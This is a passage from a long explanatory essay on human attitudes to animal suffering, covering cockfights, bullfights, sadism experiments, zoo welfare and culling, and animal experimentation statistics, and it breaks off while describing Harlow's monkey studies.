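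The stakes are therefore real but temporary. Balinese people inherit their rank, and cockfights don't change it. A defeat insults a man only for a moment, in front of people who know him. This fits poorly with costly signalling, which some researchers use to explain trophy hunting, because the audience already knows the owner's rank. Geertz compares the fight to a play. The Balinese he knew avoided open conflict almost obsessively, and he thought the cockfight let them feel rage, triumph and humiliation without lasting consequences. The birds do suffer lasting consequences, and Geertz acknowledges that the fight is "really real" only to them.

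Critics mainly object that Geertz supplied too much of this reading himself. In the 1980s, anthropologists such as James Clifford objected to treating a culture as one coherent text, because Balinese people do not all think alike. *Deeper Play*, an essay on a Balinese temple festival, adds that Geertz never gives a blow-by-blow account of a fight, and that students who read only his essay often get a distorted idea of Balinese culture. Geertz did report that almost every Balinese he asked compared cockfighting to playing with fire without getting burned, so the interpretation was not wholly his own. The criticism also applies less to his claims about betting, since an observer can see whether men bet against their cousins. Readers still have to trust him on these claims, because he states the rules about kinship without printing the figures behind them.

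### Is suffering itself the attraction?

Geertz explains why a contest might matter to men who have bet on it and whose relatives are involved, but a football match can also express the rivalry between two villages, so this doesn't explain why blood has to flow. Part of his answer to that is religious. Every Balinese cockfight is also a sacrifice to demons, and a temple festival should not begin without one. The religious explanation would not account for the crowds who watched bear-baiting at the Bear Garden.

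In *Cruelty's rewards* (Nell, 2006), the South African psychologist Victor Nell proposes a more general explanation, that the enjoyment of cruelty is a by-product of predation. Catching large prey is hard work, so predators need a strong incentive. When hyenas and lions kill and eat, they encounter the prey's terror, blood and cries. Nell thinks these cues, which he calls the "pain-blood-death complex", became rewarding. Human ancestors inherited the response when they began to hunt.

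On this account, cruelty came later, no earlier than about 1.5 million years ago, because it requires an intention to cause pain and therefore some idea of what another creature feels. Nell argues that individuals used cruelty to gain power, survival and sexual access. States later used the same excitement in public entertainments that displayed their power and glorified war.

This would explain why blood grips people's attention, but not why they enjoy watching it. People don't generally visit slaughterhouses for entertainment, even though they would see blood and hear cries there. Nell could answer that slaughterhouses lack the chase and the struggle, but Roman crowds did not always enjoy those either. At Pompey's games in 55 BC, hunters killed about twenty elephants. Cicero, who was there, wrote that the crowd pitied the animals and felt that elephants had something in common with humans.

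Two of the replies published with Nell's article are especially relevant to spectators. In *Considering the roles of affect and culture in the enactment and enjoyment of cruelty* (2006), Kosloff, Greenberg and Solomon deny that aggression and aggressive cues are rewarding in themselves. They argue that people may enjoy both when their culture gives them a meaning, such as a heroic victory over evil. In *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy* (2006), the psychiatrist George Ainslie separates the euphoria of hunting or battle from the savouring of a victim's suffering. Only the savouring seems really puzzling to him, and Nell's account of predators explains it less well than the euphoria. A man shouting for his cock to win may be wildly excited without enjoying the other bird's pain.

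### Bugs in a coffee grinder

Some people seem to enjoy cruelty. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports an experiment to find such people among psychology students, who thought the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student had to choose one of four tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water.

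Students who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs in, force down the lid and grind. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none was harmed.

Of the 71 students with usable data, 26.8% chose to kill, 26.8% chose to help, 33.8% chose the toilets and 12.7% chose the ice water. Students also answered a sadism questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Those who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of choosing to kill, after allowing for gender, fear of bugs and other unpleasant personality traits. Among high scorers, those who killed also reported more pleasure than those who chose something else, but there was no such difference among low scorers.

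The 26.8% of students who chose to grind pill bugs did not necessarily enjoy killing, because every option was unpleasant and some may simply have hated cleaning toilets more. The link with sadism is more informative, but it comes from 71 people, and its plausible size ranges from almost no effect to a very large one.

A second experiment by Buckels and colleagues gave students no unpleasant alternative to hurting someone. They played a computer game in which they could blast an opponent with noise, though the opponent never blasted them. Some had to earn each blast by counting letters in nonsense text. Only sadism predicted a willingness to do this boring work for the chance to hurt someone.

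Later researchers have mostly varied the bug-killing task instead of repeating the choice among four jobs. In a Dutch study of 120 people, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, only 11% reported more pleasure after apparently grinding pill bugs. Coldhearted people enjoyed it more but did not grind more bugs. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of the field, warns that people who score high on sadism scales do not always behave sadistically. It also describes an experiment in which participants who were led to dislike the bugs killed more of them but did not enjoy it more.

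Boredom matters too. In one of the experiments reported in *On the relation of boredom and sadistic aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2021), 129 people sat in a cubicle with a grinder and three maggots while they watched either a twenty-minute video of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. *People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) reports that 116 of them left the maggots alone, as they were free to do, and that 12 of the 13 who used the grinder had been watching the waterfall. Again, the maggots were not actually harmed. A desire for novelty and excitement seemed to explain the effect of boredom in this research. Abundance would not remove that desire, since people with plenty of food and money can still be bored.

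*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019), which reports eight studies with 2,255 participants, gives the clearest evidence that some people want the suffering itself. People high in sadism enjoyed being aggressive, but only if they believed that their target had suffered. A crowd at a baiting probably contained some people like this. But most people decline to kill something small when an experiment offers them the chance without a contest, gambling or company, so it seems unlikely that enjoyment of suffering drew most of the crowd.

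Most spectators may need only to tolerate the violence. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, which used a machine that appeared to crush ladybirds, suggests that being removed from the killing helps them do so. At a bullfight, spectators sit some distance from the bull, and someone else kills it.

### The case for the bullfight

Some defenders of bullfighting deny that people watch it for the suffering. Ernest Hemingway thought of it as a tragedy rather than a sport. In his view, the bull will almost certainly die, and the interest lies in how the man conducts himself in front of it. The crowd's behaviour partly supports this view. Spectators applaud a matador who kills cleanly and whistle at one who prolongs the bull's suffering by needing several thrusts.

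A matador's passes with the cape take years to learn, and some are beautiful, but the bull's injuries help make them possible. The lance damages the muscles the bull uses to lift its head, so it tires and carries its horns lower. The matador can then draw the bull close to his body and eventually reach over its horns with the sword. People can value this form of the art without enjoying the wounds it depends on.

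Matadors also show real courage. In 2016, a bull killed the matador Víctor Barrio in front of the audience in Teruel. But he was the first matador to die in a Spanish ring in about thirty years, while all the bulls in an afternoon's fights normally die. The danger makes the matador's conduct admirable in one respect, but the fight is still far from equal.

The French philosopher Francis Wolff defends the bullfight as a ritual that honours the bull. In his account, the bull faces its opponent as an individual, it can very occasionally win a pardon by fighting well, and the man must risk his own life to earn the right to kill it. This may well describe what a thoughtful spectator feels, but the bull gets no comfort from it because it does not know it is taking part in a ritual.

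Some defenders also argue that the bull feels little pain. Juan Carlos Illera, a physiologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, found that bulls had high levels of beta-endorphin, a natural painkiller, after a fight, and argued that it blocks much of the pain. Some Spanish vets replied that animals release endorphins in response to pain and stress, so a high level may be a sign of how badly the wounds hurt. Excitement probably dulls the pain of some injuries, as it does for soldiers. It is much less likely to dull the pain of every injury for twenty minutes, or to spare a bull with a pierced lung the distress of struggling to breathe.

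The best argument for bullfighting is that the bull lives well before it enters the ring. A fighting bull usually spends at least four years on open pasture, while most beef cattle are slaughtered much younger, often after months in a feedlot. A bull that could choose between these lives might reasonably choose the one that ends in the ring. Somebody who eats cheap beef is in a weak position to call the bullfight uniquely cruel. But farmers could raise the same bulls on the same pasture and stun them before slaughter. Defenders answer that nobody would pay for so much pasture without the bullfight, which is much like the conservation argument for trophy hunting. That argument may justify keeping the industry, but it does not explain why anyone wants to watch.

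### Does the animal have to suffer?

Cockfights and bullfights need injury, and usually death, but the animals' suffering is a side effect that the audience accepts. If a drug removed an animal's pain and fear without changing how it fought, Balinese cockfighters would lose nothing that Geertz describes. The birds would still bleed, one would still die first, and the owners would still be proud or humiliated. Most bullfighting enthusiasts would still get what they say they value, and some would be relieved.

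The drug would spoil some other entertainments. In 1598 Paul Hentzner, a German traveller, saw a show in London in which five or six men stood around a blind, chained bear and whipped it. The bear fought back and tore whips out of their hands, so there was a little danger, but the show was mostly the bear's reaction to pain. The drug would have spoiled only part of ordinary baiting. The bear and dogs could still have fought, but part of the fun was watching the bear's distress and rage.

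Real bloodless versions go further than the drug because they remove the wounds as well. In the bull games of the Camargue, in southern France, men dressed in white try to snatch ribbons and tassels from a bull's horns and leap over the barrier when it chases them. The bulls come back season after season, and the best are more famous than the men. In Spanish *recortes*, unarmed athletes dodge and vault over charging bulls. Portuguese communities in California hold bullfights in which the darts stick to a Velcro patch on the bull's back. The animals may still be frightened, but these events attract paying crowds with danger and skill alone. (The traditional Portuguese bullfight is a poor example, although people often call it bloodless. Riders still plant barbed darts in the bull, and a butcher usually kills it afterwards, out of sight.)

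Some spectators might still reject the substitute. When Mexico City's congress voted in March 2025 to allow only bullfights without killing or sharp weapons, bullfighters and their supporters protested. Some had jobs to protect, but a fan with no money in the business who objects must want something that the bloodless version leaves out. Many fans regard the kill as the moment when the matador is in most danger, and think that without it the rest is only a display of footwork, so what they would miss need not be the bull's pain. José Ortega y Gasset similarly argued that photographing an animal is no substitute for hunting it.

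## What does keeping animals for display do to them?

Keeping animals for display harms them mainly through confinement, which lasts far longer than a staged fight. People who put animals on show usually want them to stay alive, and most visitors would rather see a healthy animal than a sick one. English kings kept exotic animals at the Tower of London for about six centuries. James I liked to set mastiffs on the lions there, but most visitors came only to look.

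### From royal gifts to public gardens

Many of the Tower's early animals were diplomatic gifts. Emperor Frederick II sent Henry III three big cats in 1235, the king of Norway sent a white bear (probably a polar bear), and Louis IX of France sent an elephant in 1255. The bear's keeper let it fish in the Thames on a long rope. The elephant was given a specially built house and died within about two years. Few people in England had ever seen such animals, and hardly anyone but a king could have obtained them, so they were good evidence of how far a ruler's influence extended.

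Louis XIV arranged his collection at Versailles more systematically. In the 1660s his architect built an octagonal pavilion with enclosures fanning out around it, so that guests on the balcony could see all the animals from one place. Members of the French Academy of Sciences dissected many of the animals that died, including an elephant that had lived there for thirteen years. Curiosity was therefore already a motive in the royal menagerie, although the king funded it mainly for prestige.

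During the French Revolution, the surviving animals from the Versailles menagerie went to the Jardin des Plantes in Paris, where naturalists could study them. In London, the Zoological Society opened its garden in Regent's Park in 1828 and soon took in animals from the Tower. It was a scientific society and only began admitting the general public in 1847, partly because it needed the money. Carl Hagenbeck, a German animal dealer who also exhibited people, opened a zoo near Hamburg in 1907 with hidden moats instead of bars. Visitors liked the moats because they made the animals look free, though they may have made little difference to the animals.

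Conservation became a leading justification for zoos later still. The Bronx Zoo sent 15 bison to a reserve in Oklahoma in 1907, but most zoos kept buying wild-caught animals for decades. As wild populations shrank and treaties restricted the trade, zoos had to breed their own animals to keep displaying them, which is partly why they were interested in breeding rare species.

Private prestige matters less now as a reason to display animals, although cities still compete for the giant pandas that China lends out. People still want to see strange animals up close. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) put the number of zoo visitors at 700 million a year in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*.

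### Pacing and infant deaths

Many captive carnivores pace, walking the same route again and again. Pacing is a form of stereotypic behaviour, a sign of poor welfare, and may begin as an attempt to escape. In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared captive carnivore species to find out why some pace much more than others. *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*, a review of the needs of Amur tigers, gives some figures from their study. Depending on the species, cats paced for 10.5% to 48% of the time they were observed, and 20% to 42% of their infants died. Tigers paced for 16.4% of the time, and 32% of their infants died.

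Many wild cubs die too, so these death rates alone do not show that captivity is to blame. Comparing captive species gives better evidence. Clubb and Mason found that how widely a carnivore species roams in the wild best predicted how much it paced in captivity. People had long supposed that carnivores pace because they cannot hunt. Wide-ranging species also lost more infants. Polar bears were an extreme case, since a typical enclosure was about a millionth the size of even a small wild range. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

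Twenty years later, Mason's research group tested the idea again in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023), using newer records of pacing in 456 animals of 27 species and of 13,518 births in 42 species. Home range still predicted pacing but explained only about 18% of the differences between species, and it no longer predicted deaths among the young.

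The researchers therefore looked for something about a wide-ranging life that would do better. The most successful measure compared the distance *d* that an animal usually travels in a day with a rough minimum for the distance it travels in a year. They got the yearly figure by treating the home range, of area *A*, as a circle and taking its circumference:

ratio = *d* / 2√(π*A*)

A red fox has a high ratio because it covers much of its range every day. A polar bear has a low one because it stays in one part of an enormous range for a while before moving to another. Species with low ratios paced more and lost more young. The ratio is calculated partly from home range, so the two are not independent, but how it combines range with daily travel seems to matter, because daily distance alone did not predict pacing.

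Bandeli and colleagues suggest that itinerant animals miss making decisions about where to go, and that zoos should offer them more novelty, mental challenge and control. If so, a large, empty enclosure might help a polar bear less than a smaller one that changes. But species comparisons haven't established this, and testing it would require trials in actual enclosures.

### Longer lives

Zoo animals have food, vets and no predators, and most live longer than wild ones. Tidière and colleagues compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that 84% of the species lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore in the sample. Short-lived species gained most, probably because predators and disease kill so many of them in the wild. Species that live long and breed slowly gained less, and a few lived shorter lives in zoos.

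This finding is compatible with the infant deaths among carnivores because the study counted only animals that reached their first birthday. It measured the age by which 90% of them had died. A zoo could lose a third of its tiger cubs in their first year and still do well on this measure if the others lived to old age.

Animals can evidently live a long time in places that do not suit them. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, a 2023 study of four species, found that females in zoos and aquariums now have life expectancies 1.65 to 3.55 times those of wild females. Polar bears were one of the four species, yet a 2013 study by David Shepherdson and his colleagues found stereotypic behaviour in 85% of the 55 zoo polar bears they observed.

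King penguins show a similar split, living longer in zoos but seeming to age faster. Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, found a median survival age of nearly 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. They also took blood from 64 males and examined chemical marks on the DNA that change with age. By this measure, zoo penguins were between 2.6 and 6.5 years older than wild penguins of the same actual age. The researchers compare zoo penguins to sedentary people in rich countries, who live long but not always in good health. All the sampled birds were still alive, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones that aged fastest would die soonest.

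Elephants have caused the most argument. In the 2008 study *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues compiled records of more than 4,500 elephants. They compared 786 females in European zoos with elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and in Myanmar's state logging industry.

| Females | Median life span in zoos (zoo-born) | Median life span elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
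| African | 16.9 years | Amboseli: 56.0 years, or 35.9 counting deaths that people caused |
| Asian | 18.9 years | Myanmar (captive-born): 41.7 years |

The figure for African zoo elephants is uncertain because too few had died for the study to put an upper limit on it. But in 2005, adult females in zoos were still dying at 2.8 times the rate in Amboseli, excluding the Amboseli elephants killed by people. Among Asian elephants, a first pregnancy in a zoo had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83% in the logging camps.

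Asian elephants born in zoos died younger as adults than wild-born elephants in the same zoos. The wild-born elephants had usually arrived at about three or four years old, so something seems to have harmed the zoo-born ones before birth or in infancy. Moving an elephant between zoos also raised its risk of death for about four years. Clubb and colleagues thought stress or obesity were the likely causes.

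Zoos have since improved. A study of more than 3,000 elephants, led by the society that runs London Zoo, compared 1960–1992 with 1992–2024 (ZSL, 2026). Life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males, and survival now matches or exceeds that in Kenya's Amboseli and Samburu and in the Myanmar camps. In *ZIMS in Research*, Species360, which holds the records, attributes the gains to changes such as larger habitats, soft sand floors and better social groups. Another analysis, *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, also found that adults now live longer, but found no significant change in survival since 1960 among elephants under ten.

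The campaign group Born Free disputes the comparison with the wild. Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, points out that the new study counts elephants killed by people in its African populations. In the 2008 figures, counting such deaths lowers the median lifespan at Amboseli by twenty years. Counting them makes sense if we want to know how long elephants in Kenya live, but zoo elephants don't face poachers, so matching the survival of a population that does is a modest achievement. Lewis adds that infant survival was still lower in zoos for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes.

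Both sides have an interest here, since ZSL keeps elephants and Born Free wants zoos to stop keeping them. The improvement over time is probably real, and it does not depend on which wild elephants are used for comparison. The ZSL study acknowledges that whether zoo elephants live well is a separate question. Lewis cites a 2021 report for the UK government in which 74% of elephants in British zoos had foot problems and a third showed stereotypic behaviour.

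### Why zoos have animals to spare

Successful breeding leaves zoos with animals they have no room for. Suppose a herd of one male and six females has just enough young to replace itself. It needs six daughters and one son, but six daughters usually come with about six sons, so about five males are surplus. Animals can also be surplus because of their genes. Zoos manage many species as one population spread over several countries, and a coordinator recommends which animals should breed so that no family's genes become too common. An animal with many relatives in the programme takes up a place that one with rarer genes could have had.

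Marius, a young male giraffe at Copenhagen Zoo, was such an animal. In February 2014 staff gave him his favourite rye bread and killed him with a bolt gun. They then spent three hours cutting up the carcass in front of a crowd that included many children, and fed the meat to the lions (Smith, 2014, *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage*).

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Copenhagen Zoo kills healthy giraffe, sparking controversy*, the zoo turned down offers for Marius from several other zoos, and one of 500,000 euros from a private buyer. It said that as a member of the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA), it could not sell him to anyone outside the association who did not follow the same rules. This rule did not exclude Yorkshire Wildlife Park, an English zoo where Marius's brother lived, but Copenhagen thought any spare place there should go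 to a giraffe with more valuable genes.

Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, compared the killing to culling in deer parks. He cared that an animal had a good life, whether long or short. National Geographic (2014) reported that he also thought zoos should not tell visitors a "Disney story" in which animals never die. Contraception, which American zoos use more, would have prevented Marius's birth, but European zoos often object that it can have side effects and that it deprives animals of mating and raising young. This is a serious welfare argument against contraception, but a mother's experience of raising her calf ends the same way whether the zoo kills the calf at eighteen months or sends it to Yorkshire.

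Marius's subspecies was not endangered at the time, which weakened the conservation argument. IUCN listed it as endangered in 2018. A month after killing Marius, the zoo killed four lions. It said that killing the older lions imitated the natural change of generations in a pride, and that other lions would have killed the two cubs (DW, *Giraffe killing defended*, 2014). EAZA's director estimated in 2014 that European zoos killed 3,000 to 5,000 healthy animals a year, from tadpoles to large mammals.

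Nuremberg Zoo (2025) said it killed twelve Guinea baboons on 29 July 2025 because it had 43 in an enclosure meant for 25 adults plus their young. The group had 38 adults, 13 more than the enclosure was meant to hold, and the zoo said the overcrowding caused more bite wounds than usual.

Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* (2025) describes the alternatives. Keepers stopped using temporary contraception in 2018 because the females stayed infertile. Only two zoos had taken baboons since 2011, sixteen in all. The director of a Welsh sanctuary called the zoo's questions about space and group size insulting, and the sanctuary never answered them. The zoo had already enlarged the enclosure in 2009 and wanted its remaining space for other species.

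Staff and outside scientists chose nine adult females and three adult males after checking that none of the females was pregnant. Two died under anaesthetic, and staff shot the others in transport crates. Research institutes received tissue samples, and the zoo fed the meat to its lions, tigers and badgers.

By 2025 the zoo probably had few good options left. But it had known about the problem for fourteen years and kept breeding baboons, because it wanted a healthy group as a reserve for the wild population. Guinea baboons have declined by perhaps 20% over thirty years. Yet the zoo says there is nowhere safe to release captive animals and nobody is planning a reintroduction, so the reserve for which the twelve baboons died may never be used.

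Pro Wildlife, a German campaign group quoted by DW, blamed decades of irresponsible breeding. German law allows people to kill a vertebrate only for a reasonable cause, and the head of an association of animal-protection lawyers argued that letting animals breed too freely is not one. Hundreds of criminal complaints were still open a year later, according to *Getötete Paviane im Nürnberger Tiergarten*, and the zoo hoped for a trial that would settle the law. By then, seven of nine baboon infants at the zoo had died, according to *7 Pavianbabys im Tiergarten Nürnberg verstorben*.

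### The case against zoos and the reply

The American philosopher Dale Jamieson made the best-known case against zoos in his 1985 essay "Against Zoos". He starts from a presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity, because it stops them from gathering their own food, forming their own social groups and behaving naturally. If animals have any moral standing, he argues, people need a good reason to do this to them. He then considers four possible reasons: amusement, education, research and the preservation of species.

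Amusement seems to him far too weak a reason to keep animals in zoos. Education might be a good enough reason, but he saw little evidence that zoos provide it, and films and lectures could teach the same things. Behavioural research in zoos mostly shows how animals behave in captivity. Preservation is the most serious reason, but he doubts that a species' survival can justify a bad life for individual animals, since a species doesn't suffer. Even if survival can justify that, large breeding reserves closed to the public would preserve species better than zoos.

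The strongest reply to the presumption comes from the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit. In "Freedom and Animal Welfare" (2021), they ask whether freedom is good for an animal in itself or only because it leads to other things, such as food, company and interesting activity. If freedom is only a means, a zoo that supplies those things does not wrong the animal by confining it, and may give it a better life than it would have in the wild, where animals starve, freeze and lose most of their young. Browning and Veit want researchers to compare the welfare of wild and captive animals instead of guessing what freedom is worth to them.

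This reply works well for some species and badly for others. A small lemur that breeds readily and seldom paces may lose little by living in a good zoo. The carnivore studies suggest that a polar bear needs to choose where it goes, and it is hard to see how a zoo could give it much of that choice. Jamieson's argument also covers animals that have never lived outside captivity, though a defender of zoos can fairly ask whether a zoo-born lemur misses the forest. It probably doesn't, but the zoo-born elephants did worse than the wild-caught ones, so animals born in captivity don't necessarily find it easier.

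### Education and conservation

Since 1985, researchers have measured what zoo visitors learn. In 2015, Andrew Moss, Eric Jensen and Markus Gusset published a survey of more than 5,000 visitors to 26 zoos and aquariums around the world. The share who showed some understanding of biodiversity rose from 69.8% before the visit to 75.1% after it, and the share who could name something they could do to help rose from 50.5% to 58.8%. So zoos teach people something, but most visitors who understood biodiversity afterward had already understood it before their visit. Visitors who can name a helpful action also may not take it.

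Children may learn more. Jensen asked about 2,800 pupils to draw an animal's habitat before and after a visit to London Zoo. He found improvement in 41% of pupils on guided visits and 34% of those on unguided ones. Neither study compared the zoo with a good film, which is the comparison Jamieson's argument requires.

Captive breeding has clearly helped some species. Przewalski's horse died out in the wild in the 1960s, and the horses that live in Mongolia today came from captive herds. The Arabian oryx returned to Oman in the same way. By 1987 every living California condor was in captivity, and hundreds now live in the wild. Dalia Conde and her colleagues reported in 2011 that captive breeding had played a major role for 17 of 68 vertebrate species whose risk of extinction had fallen.

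In a 2013 study, Conde's group found that only 695 of the 3,955 species of land vertebrate in a worldwide network of zoos were threatened. In just two of 59 taxonomic orders, zoos kept a larger share of threatened species than random selection would have given them. Zoos evidently choose many animals for reasons other than conservation, and popularity with visitors is an obvious one. Bandeli and colleagues note that most zoo breeding programmes are not self-sustaining, and that the median zoo population of a carnivore species is 30 animals.

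Defenders of zoos can answer that families who come to see giraffes help fund the conservation of endangered animals that draw few visitors, such as snails. Gusset and Gerald Dick estimated that zoos and aquariums together spend about $350 million a year on conservation in the wild, or about fifty cents for each of their 700 million annual visits. This money is useful to the projects that receive it, but the amount suggests that conservation is one of the things zoos do with visitors' money rather than the main reason they exist. Saving the condor and the oryx justifies breeding those animals, in zoos if necessary, but does little to justify keeping an elephant in a cold city.

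### Fond of the animals

Most people who work in zoos or visit them like animals, and many love them. London Zoo's elephant Jumbo gave rides to thousands of children in the nineteenth century, but at night he flew into rages and broke his tusks against the walls of his house. When the zoo sold him to the American showman P. T. Barnum in 1882, children reportedly sent Queen Victoria 100,000 letters asking her to stop the sale.

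This fondness protects animals from much harm. Visitors dislike seeing an animal pace, and keepers who know an elephant well will notice when its feet hurt. Much of the improvement in zoos has probably come from people who cared about particular animals. But visitors also want to see the animal, and they would often be disappointed if it could leave or hide all day. A zoo can please them by treating a tiger's illness, enlarging its enclosure or giving it toys, but not by letting it choose to be somewhere else.

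Zoos remain crowded even though wildlife films are a harmless substitute and give better views of more natural behaviour than any zoo can. Many visitors evidently want the real animal in front of them. They don't want it to suffer, and would be glad if it were happy, but their visit depends on its confinement.

People can also be fond of some animals while accepting what happens to others. Researchers in German, Austrian and Swiss zoos found that 78% of visitors showed no negative reaction when they watched predators eat animals from the zoo's own collection. Nuremberg Zoo had 1.14 million visitors in 2024, according to Stadt Karlsruhe's *Besucherzahlen der Zoos in Deutschland*. After the zoo killed the baboons, it received death threats against its staff. A year later, idowa's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026) reported that families and school groups were again coming in large numbers to admire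 the lions and their cubs, applaud the dolphins and buy ice cream.

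## How much animal experimentation is driven by curiosity?

The results of animal experiments often have a practical use, and regulators sometimes require them. Curiosity is the most plausible motive in basic research, which accounts for about half of the experiments on animals in Great Britain and about a third in the EU. The share done mainly out of curiosity is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much, because official counts record an experiment's purpose and not the experimenter's reasons.

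### What the experiments are for

A neuroscientist doing basic research might record from cells in a mouse's brain to learn how the brain recognises a place. Applied research aims to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease, for example by giving a new drug to mice with tumours. Companies run legally required tests to show a regulator that a chemical is safe or that a batch of vaccine is strong enough. Teaching includes surgeons practising an operation on an anaesthetised pig.

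The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) gives the latest British figures. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) gives the latest figures for the EU and Norway, which cover 2023.

| Purpose | Great Britain, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 54% | 34.4% |
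| Applied research | 26% | 36.7% |
| Legally required testing | 19% | 13% |
| Routine production of antibodies, blood products and so on | Included in testing | 5.3% |
| Teaching, conservation and other | 1% | 10.6% (teaching and training: 1.7%) |
| Total | 1.32 million experimental procedures | 8.08 million uses |

More than half of the EU's applied research on animals concerned animal diseases, nutrition or welfare rather than human medicine, and much of that work used fish. The purpose of experiments also varies by species. In Britain, legally required tests made up 88% of experimental procedures on monkeys and 73% of those on dogs, while all 91 procedures on cats were for basic research.

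British laboratories carried out another 1.22 million procedures to create and breed genetically altered animals, nearly all of them mice and fish. They created 88% of new genetic lines for basic research, so basic research accounts for more animals than the table shows.

Laboratories also report how much each animal suffered. In Britain, 49% of experimental procedures were mild, 29% moderate and 1.3% severe. Another 17% hurt less than a needle prick, and in 4% the animal never woke from the anaesthetic. In the EU, 52% were mild or less, 36% moderate and 8.7% severe, and in 3.1% the animal never woke from the anaesthetic. A severe procedure causes a major departure from an animal's usual health, such as a long illness in which it needs help to eat and drink. The European Commission advises against comparing severity between countries because countries do different kinds of work, and the same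 caution applies to comparing Britain with the EU. Severe suffering occurs in basic research as well as in safety tests. Basic research on the nervous system accounted for 88,292 severe uses in the EU, about 14% of all uses in that field.

### What the counts leave out

The British count covers vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not insects or crabs. It includes only procedures that might hurt an animal at least as much as a skilled injection would, so it leaves out animals that staff kill for their tissues without a prior procedure. It also leaves out ordinary mice that breeders produce but nobody uses. A separate Home Office count put such unused animals at about 1.8 million in 2017. The severity ratings exclude any harm from transport and housing, although a mouse may spend most of its life in a small cage.

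Worldwide numbers are much less certain. In 2019, Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez, who worked for the campaign group Cruelty Free International, published an estimate for 2015. They took official statistics from 37 countries and adjusted them to the EU's definitions. For another 142 countries, they predicted animal use from the number of scientific papers each country published. This gave 79.9 million animals, compared with 58.3 million in a similar estimate for 2005. Adding animals killed for their tissues, surplus animals, and genetically altered animals kept for breeding brought the total to 192.1 million.

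More than half of the larger figure is therefore extrapolated from a prediction. Such estimates can differ widely. American law does not require laboratories to report most of their mice and rats, so researchers have to estimate the number. Taylor and Alvarez's model implied that the United States used roughly 15 million animals of all kinds. In 2021 Larry Carbone, a laboratory-animal vet, used the records of some large institutions to estimate that the country used 111 million mice and rats alone. Neither estimate includes a figure for basic research.

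### Curiosity, careers and hope

Even an accurate count of basic research would not measure how much of it is driven by curiosity, because scientists can have other motives. In Britain, 58% of basic research on animals concerns the nervous system, the immune system or cancer. Someone who studies how tumours grow may be fascinated by cells, motivated by a parent's death from cancer, or both. The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that "basic" and "applied" are not opposites, because a scientist can seek a fundamental understanding of a subject chosen for its usefulness, as Louis Pasteur did when he studied microbes.

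Scientists also need publications to get jobs and grants, and a laboratory with a colony of mice, trained staff and a record of publishing on mice has good reasons to propose another mouse experiment. The UK government lists "institutional commitment" to animal models, and worry about what peers and journals will accept, among the barriers to other methods. What scientists write in applications doesn't settle their motives, because applicants for a British licence have to state the expected benefits of their project. Even someone who mainly wants to know how memory works has a reason to mention dementia.

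There is some evidence on scientists' motives in general. The economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that individual young biologists had received. Employers who let them do and publish their own science tended to offer them less money. Biologists who took those jobs were in effect paying to do science, much as hunters pay to hunt, although publishing also builds a reputation. For a 2011 paper, the sociologist Alice Lam surveyed 735 scientists at British universities about why they commercialised their research. She found that they differed a good deal in whether money ("gold"), recognition ("ribbon") or the satisfaction of solving problems ("puzzle") mattered most to them.

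Neither study was specifically about animal experiments, and there is little direct evidence about why people do them. Most of these people probably have several motives. Abundance would remove the need for a salary, but not the wish to solve a puzzle or to be the first to publish the solution.

### Harlow's monkeys

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, knew that monkeys are curious too. In 1950 he and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a puzzle made of pins, hooks and hasps, and the monkeys took it apart day after day without a food reward. Later in the decade he studied why infants love their mothers. Many psychologists thought a baby becomes attached to its mother because she feeds it. Harlow doubted this, partly because infant monkeys in his laboratory clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and became distressed when staff took the pads away.

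*The Nature of Love* (1958) describes an experiment in which staff took monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth. Eight of them grew up in separate cages, each with two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire mesh and the other covered in soft towelling. Four infants got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth mother. If feeding created attachment, the infants fed by the wire mother should have preferred it.

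All eight infant monkeys spent most of their time on the cloth mother, and those that fed from the wire one seldom stayed on it much longer than they needed to drink. When Harlow frightened infants with a toy bear that beat a drum, they ran to the cloth mother, and after a while many calmed down enough to look at the toy. In a strange room without the cloth mother, they often froze, crouched or screamed.

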